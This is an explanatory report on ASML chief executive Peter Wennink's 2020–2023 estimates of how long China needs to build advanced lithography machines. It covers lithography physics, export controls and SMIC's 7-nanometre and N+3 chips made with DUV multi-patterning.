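# Peter Wennink's estimates of how far China lags in advanced lithography

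## Lithography machines, ASML and three ways to measure a lag

A lithography machine, or scanner, uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, sells the type of scanner needed to make the most advanced chips. Export rules keep ASML's best machines out of China. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive from 2013 to April 2024, publicly estimated how long China would need to build such machines itself.

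Wennink joined ASML as finance chief in 1999, after being a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and retired on 24 April 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML CEO Peter Wennink retires, replaced by Christophe Fouquet*. Martin van den Brink, the technology chief and co-president, left on the same day, under a succession plan that ASML (2023) had published the previous November. Wennink therefore knew the company's costs, customers and suppliers first-hand, but van den Brink was responsible for the engineering. Wennink also had a commercial interest in sales to China, which brought in 14% of ASML's revenue in 2022, according to Asia Times, and 41% of its system sales in 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

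ASML sold 535 systems in 2025 and took in €32.7 billion, including service revenue, according to its *Strategic report*. Its customers, chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, buy two main kinds of scanner. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most of the layers in any chip, and the best of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The most capable DUV type, immersion DUV, holds a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and print the finest layers. The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon also make lithography machines, but neither sells EUV machines.

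### How a scanner prints, and how finely

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer. For each layer, they deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, expose it in the scanner, develop the image, etch away the uncovered parts of the film and strip off the remaining resist. During exposure, the scanner shines light through a mask or reflects light off it. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size, and optics shrink the image onto the wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes how the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

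In a factory, a lithography machine must print fine lines, align each layer exactly with the one below, and process enough wafers per hour to pay for itself. A prototype can print fine lines and still be useless for production if it aligns layers poorly or runs too slowly.

One formula, the Rayleigh criterion, governs the fineness:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes the factor k1 as "a collection of everything else", including how the light strikes the mask. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* puts the physical limit at 0.25.

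That limit comes from how fine lines scatter light. A row of lines on the mask splits the light into separate beams, and the lines on the wafer are the stripes that form where two of those beams overlap, so the optics must catch at least two. Finer lines spread the beams wider. At the limit, the two beams just enter at opposite edges of the optics, and the stripes repeat at a distance of the wavelength divided by twice the aperture. Half of that distance is 0.25 × wavelength / aperture. If the lines are any finer, one beam misses the optics and the wafer receives an even blur.

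The best immersion DUV machines have an aperture of 1.35, which is possible only because of the water; in air the value cannot exceed 1. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. The two limits are then:

- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres

EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter, but the aperture of the optics is about four times smaller, so the resolution is only about 3.5 times finer. Factories work somewhat above these limits. At a k1 of 0.3, the figures would be 43 and 12 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV machines, called high-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the limit to about 6 nanometres. The company expects them to start supporting volume production in 2027.

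Both limits apply to a single exposure. Chipmakers can get below 36 nanometres with DUV by multi-patterning, which means building one fine layer through several exposures or deposition and etch steps, but this takes longer and causes more defects. A "7-nanometre" chip does not contain lines with a 7-nanometre half-pitch, because the name of a node, or generation of chip manufacturing, is a label rather than a measurement.

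### What is inside an EUV machine

The machine has to make its 13.5-nanometre light from plasma, because no lamp or laser gives off usable light at that wavelength. A generator fires tiny droplets of tin through a near-vacuum, and a powerful laser turns each one into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma emits a burst of EUV light. In the latest commercial machines this happens 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The German firm Trumpf supplies the laser. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, and Asia Times says this American content is why Washington can block exports of a Dutch machine.

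Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machines send the light through a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss of Germany makes the mirror system, which has more than 100 precisely engineered layers. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for one high-NA machine contain around 65,000 parts and take a year to produce. ASML owns nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes these optics, and the subsidiary supplies EUV optics only to ASML.

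Below the mirrors, a moving table called the wafer stage positions the wafer to within a nanometre, and the machine checks and corrects the position 20,000 times a second. The Dutch firm VDL is the key supplier for the stage and for the robot arms that carry wafers in and out of the vacuum. ASML's own team in Connecticut builds the unit that moves the mask. Software reads the sensors, corrects errors between exposures and predicts how a mask pattern will blur so that engineers can adjust for it beforehand. According to ASML, the machines could not print today's features without this software.

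ASML makes rather little of this itself. About 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside, and the company had 5,100 suppliers in 2025 across all its products. It describes its own role as that of "architects and integrators". Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, by the count in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study that uses ASML's history to estimate China's. (For the larger high-NA machine Nikkei Asia speaks of millions, so a good deal depends on what one calls a part.)

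For anyone trying to copy the machine, this arrangement matters more than the number of parts, because no single set of blueprints would be enough. Fouquet told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly "don't know at all" how the optics work. A country that wants to build the whole machine needs its own equivalents of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, and a firm that can make their products work together. It has to be good at all of these, since one weak part holds back the rest.

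### How long it took ASML

Fundamental research on EUV goes back to the 1980s. Commercial development began in 1997, when an American-led industry consortium formed, and ASML joined it two years later. The AI Futures Project sets out the dates that followed, together with those for DUV:

| Stage | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Development starts | 1988 (Nikon's first research machine) | 1997 |
| First immersion or EUV machine ships | 2004 | 2006 |
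| ASML ships a model fit for volume production at advanced nodes | 2015 | 2017 |
| Leading chipmakers use it in volume | 2018 (7 nm) | 2019 (7 nm), 2020 (5 nm) |

The last two rows of the DUV column show how long it took to push immersion technology as far as 7 nanometres. Chipmakers had used immersion machines in volume for older nodes long before 2018.

EUV took 22 years to go from the consortium to volume use, including 13 years after customers received the first machines. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of making the light bright enough. ASML's first prototype system, in 2010, delivered one watt of EUV light, which let customers expose a few wafers very slowly. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, partly by discovering that flattening each tin droplet before the main laser pulse produces more light. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to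 keep the work going. Canon and Nikon also worked on EUV but never produced a commercial machine.

A latecomer would not have to repeat every step. ASML, for instance, tried xenon as its plasma fuel before settling on tin, and a latecomer would know to use tin from the start. But it would still need years of running wafers in a customer's factory, which took up more than half of ASML's timetable.

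### What China may buy

No EUV machine has reached China under the export rules. The first sale, to the chipmaker SMIC, fell through in 2019 under American pressure. From 1 September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and all later immersion DUV models (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*, 2023). In October 2023 the United States restricted mid-range immersion machines for a limited number of advanced factories, and by the new year the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of the newest models (ASML, *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from Washington (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). China could still obtain some of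 these older machines, because a licence requirement is not a ban. A stricter American bill, the MATCH Act, had not passed by 26 November 2026 (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

### Three measures of a lag

The difference between buying a machine and building one is also why the phrase "X years behind" can mean at least three things.

Chip lag is the number of years between a leading firm's first volume production at a node and a Chinese firm's. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, so the lag for that node runs from 2018 until a Chinese chipmaker reaches volume production. Chip lag does not depend on who built the machines, so a Chinese chipmaker using Dutch scanners can have a short lag even if China's toolmakers offer nothing comparable.

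Tool lag is the number of years between ASML reaching a stage with a type of machine and a Chinese toolmaker reaching the same stage. The stage has to be named precisely, because a vague term can cover many years of development. The AI Futures Project points out that one could have called ASML's EUV machines "pre-commercial" at any time from 2006 to 2019. A Chinese machine described the same way might match ASML's machines from either end of those 13 years.

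Time to self-sufficiency is the number of years until China can make advanced chips with its own machines and parts. Wennink's 15 years, counted from 2021, was a forecast of this kind. A prototype built from imported parts does not count as self-sufficiency, but a Chinese machine does not have to be as good as ASML's. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese progress in lithography could take five, ten or 15 years, and that the result was very unlikely to compete with ASML's machines but would be "good enough for China".

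These measures give different numbers even for a single machine. The AI Futures Project judges that a Chinese EUV prototype reported in 2025 roughly equals the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, a tool lag of 17 to 19 years. ASML then needed 12 to 14 years to reach volume production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so at ASML's pace China would get there between 2037 and 2039. This wait is five years shorter than the tool lag because ASML reached that milestone five years before the prototype was reported. If China works faster than ASML did, both the wait and the eventual tool lag shrink. Meanwhile, the chip lag might not change, or it might shrink for an unrelated reason, such as SMIC getting more out of the DUV machines it has already imported.

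## What Wennink said about China, 2020 to mid-2023

Reporters began to press Wennink about China because the Dutch government had not renewed ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine there. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and a renewal normally takes eight weeks, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The matter dominated the press conference on ASML's annual results in January 2020, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), from the trade site Optics.org. Wennink explained there that EUV machines, unlike older ones, fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement that restricts exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member, so ASML needs a special licence to ship EUV machines there. He said the delay would have "zero impact" on ASML's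 finances because the machines would go to other countries instead.

In a Bloomberg Radio interview the same month, Wennink said that anyone making next-generation chips needs EUV and "there is basically only one place where they can get it" (Bloomberg, *ASML chief dismisses US-China tensions as headache for business*). He did not say how long that would last, though ASML insisted in 2020 that the know-how involved made its technology virtually impossible to copy.

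### The 15 years

At an online industry event on 14 April 2021, Wennink argued that export controls were "not the right way to manage your economic risks" and would lead to lost jobs and income outside China. Citing US Commerce Department estimates, he said a complete break in the chip trade would mean losing $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 jobs in the United States. He predicted that China would need a long time to build its own chip equipment because it lacked access to foreign technology, but that non-Chinese companies would eventually be shut out of one of the largest chip markets. Bloomberg's *US-China tech war* paraphrases this forecast and gives no timeframe more precise than "a long time".

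Wennink gave a figure nine days later, in an interview with POLITICO at ASML's headquarters (Cerulus, 2021, *Chipmaker CEO says Washington's anti-China tech blockade is a bad idea*). He said export controls would force China to strive for "real tech sovereignty", and "In 15 years' time they'll be able to do it all by themselves". By then, he said, the market for European suppliers "will be gone". He wanted the European Union to be tough with China over intellectual property and fair competition, but to keep selling it high-end technology. According to Techzine's *ASML CEO warns Europe not to ban export of technology to China*, he preferred mutual dependency, which would let the EU nudge China towards decisions the EU prefers.

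Fifteen years is the only estimate of China's lag in Wennink's reported statements from 2020 to mid-2023. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave a similar estimate in April 2023, when he told Bloomberg that a rival would need "a decade or more" to replicate what ASML has. He was counting the machine, the supply chain and know-how that is "in the heads of people". Yuan, writing for the Chinese trade service JW Insights, reports both men's remarks together, so readers could easily attribute Dassen's estimate to Wennink by mistake.

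Wennink's estimate of how long China would need to become self-sufficient, counted from April 2021, runs to 2036. He did not compare Chinese machines with ASML's, so the estimate does not mean that China was 15 years behind ASML in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* reports an estimate of the lag from his successor, Fouquet, who said the ban on EUV exports would keep China that far behind the West. Fouquet stressed that the bans hold China back, while Wennink stressed that they drive it to become independent. Both could be right, since a country can stop needing imports while it is still well behind.

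In the POLITICO quotation, "it all" could mean EUV machines, every tool in a chip factory or the whole chip industry, and a wider meaning makes the forecast bolder. "Be able to" covers capability but not cost or volume, so China would arguably fulfil the forecast even if it made advanced chips slowly and at a loss. The printed quotation also has an ellipsis between the sentence about export controls and the sentence with the number. Wennink clearly presented the 15 years as a consequence of shutting China out, but what he said in between might have qualified it.

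He also didn't estimate how long China would take if it could still buy ASML's machines. If he thought bans would speed China up, that estimate should have been longer than 15 years. Without it, we can't tell how much time he thought the bans would save China.

### Physics and suppliers

On 19 January 2022, the day of ASML's next annual results, Wennink sounded less sure that China would succeed. He thought it unlikely for the time being that the country would master top-end lithography on its own, because ASML relies on constant innovation and combines parts that only non-Chinese suppliers can provide. But he would not rule it out, saying that the Chinese know the same laws of physics and were certainly trying. This account comes from Huanqiu's *光刻机巨头ASML称仍未获得向中国出口最新光刻机许可* (2022), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Manly Batteries' *It is unlikely that China will make a top-notch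 lithography machine independently* (2022) gives substantially the same account in English, but it sometimes calls him "Peter Wen" and appears to have been translated back from Chinese, so its wording is unreliable.

For much of 2022, Wennink talked about how countries depend on China and on one another. *ASML Warns Against U.S. Push to Block Equipment Sales to China* (Electronic Design, 2022) reports that on a 20 July call, as Washington pushed for wider restrictions, he told investors that China was a very significant supplier of mainstream chips and that "we just have to be careful what we are doing". In September he spoke at the opening of the academic year at Eindhoven University of Technology. The published excerpt, *Global chip ambitions require collaboration, grit and talent* (Wennink, 2022), has a section headed "There can be no technological sovereignty without deep, global collaboration".

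That seems to conflict with the 2021 forecast. If nobody can be sovereign without collaboration, China should not be able to "do it all" alone by 2036. Wennink did not discuss the conflict. But the speech was mainly about how the industry makes breakthroughs, and a latecomer building a kind of machine that already exists needs fewer of them. He may also have meant that working alone is a poor choice, which a country makes only when it can no longer buy from others. His remarks four months later support that reading.

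By late January 2023, the Netherlands was close to joining new American-led curbs, and Wennink had complained to the newspaper NRC that "ASML has already sacrificed", as Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022) reports. On 25 January, he told Bloomberg that Chinese chipmakers "have to compete" with global rivals and therefore want foreign machines. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there." His best-known line on the subject, "The laws of physics in China are the same as here", comes from the same interview, which The Edge Malaysia carries.

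The point about physics is correct. The Rayleigh criterion is the same in Shanghai as in Veldhoven, and tin plasma emits the same light, so physics does not prevent others from matching ASML's machines. The obstacles Wennink named in 2022 were engineering and suppliers, and a determined country can reduce both with money, people and time, so "hard to copy" and "they will get there" are consistent. But the point about physics would be equally true if China needed five years or fifty, so it cannot be used to estimate how long China will take.

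Wennink returned to the subject at ASML's annual meeting on 26 April 2023 (ASML, *Annual General Meeting of Shareholders 2023*, 2023). The Dutch government had said the month before that it would adopt restrictions of its own. Wennink said it was "logical" for China to develop chip equipment when it could not buy it abroad. Sterling, reporting for Reuters, adds that Wennink was not worried that any rival was close to a competing top-end product. Asia Financial's *Access to China 'Essential' as it Develops Chips* quotes him as continuing, "But it can happen of course, so it is absolutely essential" that ASML keep its access to the Chinese market.

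Wennink's confidence in China seems to have grown between January 2022 and January 2023, from "unlikely" to "ultimately they will get there". The United States had greatly tightened its export rules in October 2022, and his shift is consistent with his theory that tighter rules make Chinese success more likely. He neither repeated nor revised his 15-year estimate in these later remarks.

### His argument, and how well it holds

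Put together, the statements make one argument:

1. Chinese chipmakers have to compete with foreign ones, so they buy the best machines they can get. While ASML may sell to them, they have little reason to accept a worse Chinese machine.
2. A ban takes that option away. The chipmakers turn to Chinese toolmakers, and China as a whole puts more effort into building machines.
3. No law of nature stands in the way, so the effort succeeds in the end.
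4. China then no longer needs foreign suppliers, and they lose the market.

Good evidence supports the claim that a ban would strengthen Chinese industry. Asia Times reported that China had about 80 makers of chip equipment in January 2023, but that they held only about 15% of their home market and 5% of the world market. It argues that sanctions may be such firms' only chance to gain the experience and scale they need to compete. This matters a great deal in lithography, because a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has no commercial reason to spend years running wafers on a local prototype.

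China wanted its own chip equipment long before the bans. The toolmaker AMEC dates from 2004, and a former ASML employee founded Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing maker of chip equipment and software, in 2014, both well before the EUV licence lapsed in 2019. Wennink's claim, as reported by POLITICO, that export controls "force" China to strive for sovereignty is therefore too strong. The earlier start is consistent with his weaker claim that pressure would speed up China's existing efforts. In January 2023 he said that further bans would accelerate China's plan to develop its own lithography tools, as Asia Times reported, and he told Bloomberg that pressure would make the Chinese "double up their efforts".

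Even so, more effort does not guarantee faster progress, because bans also take away some of what China needs to make it. On 14 April 2021, Wennink himself said China would need a long time because it lacked access to foreign technology. The American rules of October 2022 also restricted US citizens from working with Chinese chipmakers, which deprived China of experienced people as well as machines. Bans bring self-sufficiency forward only if the extra effort outweighs these losses. Wennink assumed it would. He may be right, especially over 15 years, since the losses are greatest at the start and the new suppliers improve with time, but he gave no evidence for it in any of his statements.

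The purpose of the bans also matters. By Bloomberg's summary, Wennink thought controls would fail to halt China's technological progress. Someone who supports export controls could accept all four steps and still disagree with him, because 15 years without home-made advanced chips might be all the delay Washington hopes for. Such a person would accept losing the Chinese market in exchange. Wennink thought that loss was too great, and it would fall largely on companies like his.

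He never explained how he arrived at 15 years. He gave no range or probability and did not say which machine China would have to build, or in what numbers. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports a more definite forecast from the bank UBS, which expects high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion DUV machines within two to five years. In Wennink's defence, he was answering a journalist's questions about trade policy, and he knew better than almost anyone how much time and money ASML's machines had taken. The figure is also reasonable, since a latecomer with a working example to follow might save a third of the 22 years that EUV took. Dassen's "decade or more", counted from 2023, gives 2033 or later, which is consistent with Wennink's figure, but estimates from two executives of the same company are hardly independent. It seems best to treat 2036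 as an informed guess that could be wrong by several years in either direction.

### ASML's interest in the answer

Wennink was arguing against rules that stopped his company from selling. ASML's sales to China roughly quadrupled between 2016 and 2022, according to Asia Times. In October 2020, Wennink said that China had brought in about 21% of revenue in the latest quarter and that sales to domestic Chinese customers would pass €1 billion that year (Caixin Global, 2020). The South China Morning Post reported that ASML sold China about €2.2 billion of DUV equipment a year in 2021 and 2022. The DUV business depended on China more than the country's 14% share of 2022 revenue suggests, because EUV machines, which China could not buy, made up 46% of revenue. Asia Times calculates that China accounted for 26% of the rest.

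He also expected Chinese demand to grow. At the 2023 annual meeting he mentioned a Chinese carmaker whose electric vehicle plans would require "six or seven full-fledged logic semiconductor factories" that did not yet exist, according to Silicon UK's *ASML Boss Warns Of Chip Supply Uncertainty*. ASML hoped to equip such factories, so the claim that bans backfire suited its commercial interests.

One counterargument is that ASML did not need China in the short run and even stood to gain from the dispute. It had more orders than it could fill. "It doesn't matter to us where the chips are manufactured," Wennink said of EUV, in a report by van Gerven for the trade magazine Bits & Chips. Optics.org's *Wennink: 'Worldwide ecosystem decoupling'* pointed out in 2021 that if the United States, Europe and Asia all build their own chip factories, the industry becomes less efficient and buys more scanners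 overall. Wennink conceded this in January 2023, calling the drive for technological sovereignty positive for ASML on balance, "but that's a bit selfish". *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese* (Meyer, 2023) reports the remark and quotes a Citi analyst who did not expect a ban on the most advanced DUV systems to "meaningfully alter ASML's long-term growth prospects". If that is right, Wennink was warning against a policy that would have cost his company little and might have brought it extra orders.

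This reply is only partly convincing. Wennink often played down the bans when he presented results, an occasion when a chief executive has every reason to reassure investors. His remark about where chips are made concerned EUV, which ASML could sell elsewhere, but the dispute of 2022 and 2023 was about DUV. Above all, he was warning of a future loss, once China had its own machines, so full order books in 2023 do not show that ASML had nothing at stake. He did not pretend to be neutral, either. In 2024, according to TechSpot, he denied being a friend of China and said his allegiance was to customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders.

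It is harder to tell whether this interest would have made his estimate shorter or longer. A short estimate would have made the bans look futile, which helped ASML in The Hague and Washington. A long one would have reassured shareholders that no competitor was near. Fifteen years suits both purposes, so ASML's interest is a better reason to discount Wennink's advice on export controls than to move his 2036 date earlier or later.

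## The 7-nanometre chips SMIC made on DUV machines

In January 2023, when Wennink told Bloomberg that China would ultimately develop its own machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips made on imported machines. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had analysed one from a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. Sales may have begun a year earlier, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Mining chips are easier to make with a new process because they lack the dense memory blocks that a phone processor needs.

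A phone processor followed on 29 August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro during a visit to China by the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* recounts that TechInsights and Bloomberg News took the phone apart and found features on its main chip, the Kirin 9000S, that pointed to SMIC. SMIC had used its second 7-nanometre process, N+2. The research firm SemiAnalysis studied the TechInsights images and judged that N+2 had the density of a true 7-nanometre process and that its transistors looked clean. Its chief analyst, Dylan Patel, wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the chip was on a par with Qualcomm phone chips that were one to two years old.

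The chip caused a stir in Washington, where rules from December 2020 were meant to keep SMIC from going below 10 nanometres. Van Gerven (2023), in *US' China policy is at a crossroads*, thought people should have expected it. TSMC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and patterned them entirely with immersion DUV machines, when SMIC could still buy most Western equipment freely. The main scanner TSMC used for them was ASML's NXT:1980i, which SMIC could still import when the phone came out.

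TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and Huawei was using SMIC's in 2023, a lag of about five years. Counting SMIC's earlier mining chips instead would give a lag of three or four years, but SMIC made those in small quantities. CSIS counts from 2019, when TSMC had fully scaled up, and gets four to five years. Raimondo said in September 2023 that there was "no evidence" China could make such chips at scale. But Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones that year, half of them with 7-nanometre chips, and 20 million processors would count as volume production by most standards.

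### How multi-patterning works

The lowest wiring layer in N+2 has a pitch, or repeat distance, of about 40 nanometres. Its half-pitch of about 20 nanometres is well below the 36 that a single immersion exposure can reach, so SMIC has to build the layer in stages.

One way is to split the pattern between two masks. Each mask carries every second line, at a pitch of 80 nanometres, which the machine can print easily, and the second exposure prints its lines between those of the first. The weakness is alignment. If the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres instead of all measuring 20.

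The other way, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure to make the dense lines:

1. Print lines of a temporary material at a pitch of 80 nanometres and trim them to a width of 20.
2. Deposit a film 20 nanometres thick over everything, including the sides of the lines.
3. Etch straight down, so that the film disappears from the flat surfaces and stays on the sides.
4. Remove the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, and the walls repeat every 40 nanometres.
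5. Etch the pattern of the walls into the layer below, then use further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

The thickness of the film sets the spacing, and it is easier to control than the position of a second exposure. A pitch of 30 nanometres takes two rounds of doubling, because with one round the scanner would have to print at a pitch of 60 nanometres, a half-pitch of 30, which is too fine for it. The chipmaker instead prints at a pitch of 120 nanometres and doubles the number of lines twice, which cuts the pitch to 60 and then to 30. SemiAnalysis describes this quadruple patterning as generally the furthest that a generation of DUV machines can economically go.

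Deposition and etching machines, supplied largely by American firms, do most of the extra work. The scanner still has to make the cuts, and each mask must line up with what is already on the wafer.

### Yield, cost and volume

Each step that multi-patterning adds can ruin some chips. If it added 30 steps and 99% of chips survived each one, about 74% would survive all 30 (0.99 to the power of 30). At 98% per step, about 55% would survive, and at 99.9%, about 97% would. A small improvement in control can therefore greatly increase the share of chips that survive.

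Estimates of SMIC's yield in 2023 varied widely. CSIS wrote that it could be as low as 15%. Patel called a similar figure of 10% nonsense and repeated a rumour from China of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on its newer processes. If defects fall at random, 87% of one-square-centimetre chips would have no defects at that rate. A 15% yield would imply about 1.9 defects per square centimetre, more than 13 times as many. Some chips without defects still fail because they run too slowly or too hot. Patel had no figure for those, but he took the small differences between individual phones as a good sign.

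A teardown cannot reveal SMIC's yield, because phones on sale contain only chips that passed testing. Huawei's sales plans make the lowest yield estimates hard to believe, but the Chinese state was subsidising production and might have tolerated a yield too low for a commercial firm.

Patel also estimated that making 5-nanometre chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55% to 60%. Lithography accounts for only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by 17% or 18%, which he rounded to 20%. Lower yields would add to that. The analyst Richard Windsor was more pessimistic. According to Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker*, he suspected that multi-patterned chips were already reducing SMIC's profit margins, and said TSMC had found the yields uneconomic. His claim about TSMC can hardly apply to 7 nanometres,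 where the company reached more than 100,000 wafers a month on DUV machines.

SMIC's recent accounts are not enough to choose between them. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. But these figures cover the whole company, and *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes Chinese chipmakers' success in the first half of 2026 largely to older nodes. SMIC is evidently profitable enough to absorb any losses on its 7-nanometre chips.

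Patel reported that SMIC's first 7-nanometre factory would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by mid-2024. He assumed that each could expose 165 wafers an hour and that every wafer needed 60 exposures. Running day and night, the 15 scanners could make about 1.8 million exposures a month, enough for 30,000 finished wafers. He thought that, even at a 50% yield, this would be enough for over 10 million chips a year the size of Nvidia's H100, then its leading AI chip.

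Supply has not kept up with demand, whatever the true figure. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability.

### N+3, the process after the Mate 60 Pro

SMIC's next step was its N+3 process, used to make the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Kirin 9030 for SemiAnalysis and, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared it with a cheap phone chip made on N6, TSMC's refined 7-nanometre process, which uses some EUV.

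| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of that layer | quadruple | double |

SMIC packs transistors about 5% more densely than TSMC does on N6, without EUV, but this requires quadruple patterning on a layer where TSMC uses double patterning. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, are already near the limit of double patterning. The fins, the upright strips of silicon that form the transistors, appear to start from lines printed 128 nanometres apart, whose density is doubled twice to reach a spacing of 32 nanometres.

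TechInsights also examined the chip and saw little improvement in the transistors' basic dimensions, according to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. Ahmad and Wagner, however, measured a gate spacing 9.5% tighter than in N+2. Both analyses place N+3 short of 5 nanometres. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, whom 3DTested quotes, expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC has packed the wiring so tightly, but he gives no measured yield.

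In 2023, Patel expected SMIC to make a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on schedule, but its density was about 13% below that figure. TSMC began 5-nanometre production in 2020, so by mid-2026 SMIC trailed by roughly six years at that node and the gap was still growing, compared with a five-year lag at 7 nanometres.

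SemiAnalysis placed Huawei's Kirin 9000S one to two years behind Qualcomm, but later found the Kirin 9030 Pro similar to three-year-old Android flagships. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of this gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process.

Ahmad and Wagner think a further process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips without EUV. It would need quadruple patterning on more layers and be a harder step than the last one. They also report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to another chipmaker, Hua Hong. The licensing could ease the capacity shortage even if SMIC's most advanced process does not improve.

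### Wennink's explanation, before and after the phone

Wennink described SMIC's method in the NRC interview of December 2022, eight months before the Mate 60 Pro appeared. He explained that repeating the deposition and etching steps gives finer chips, and that SMIC had pushed the limits of DUV "with more deposition and etching machines". IO+'s *Chinese export ban on ASML is shortsighted, hypocritical, and counterproductive* includes the passage in English. He was arguing that the EUV ban was unfair because it had cost ASML sales, while American toolmakers gained from the extra steps and earned up to a third of their revenue in China.

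Wennink was right about the technique, and the American firms did supply most of the equipment, as van Gerven's *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question* also reports. But the passage doesn't address China's ability to build a scanner. The "ten to fifteen years" he mentions in the interview is the average age of the chip technology in military equipment, according to Techzine's *ASML CEO questions export restrictions*, not an estimate of China's lag. He was arguing that a ban on the newest machines would do little to keep chips from the Chinese army.

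On 4 September 2023, six days after the phone's launch, Wennink talked about China on the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur. Eppinga's English account draws on the Dutch video from the public broadcaster NOS, "ASML-topman Wennink over de chipoorlog" ("ASML chief Wennink on the chip war"). In Asia Financial's translation, Wennink called the complete isolation of China "hopeless". He said there were 1.4 billion Chinese, many of them smart, who would find solutions the West had not thought of: "You force them to become very innovative." The word "futile", often associated with this interview, is a paraphrase by Kwok (2023) in *Huawei's success reveals futility of US sanctions*, an opinion piece in China Daily's Hong Kong edition.

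In *ASML CEO warns against 'compelling China to be innovative'*, Liang and Lin connect Wennink's remarks with Huawei's new chip, but this is their own inference. According to Kwok, Wennink gave China's success with electric cars and batteries as his example.

The Kirin 9000S is a poor example of a solution nobody had thought of, because TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips the same way five years earlier. Huawei's later plans fit Wennink's prediction better. Its "LogicFolding" design splits a block of circuitry between chips stacked face to face, which shortens the wires and fits more transistors into the same footprint. Huawei aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. However, other firms also stack chips, and Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a 2026 AMD product reaches 460 million when counted the same way.

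### What the phone proved about export controls

Chinese state media presented the Mate 60 Pro as proof that American sanctions had failed. Patel agreed that they were failing, but said this was because they were too weak. Toolmakers could sell SMIC almost anything by labelling it for 28-nanometre production, and the NXT:1980i was still on sale. He listed some twenty further restrictions, including limits on photoresist and on servicing existing machines, and thought that together they could halt China's chip industry.

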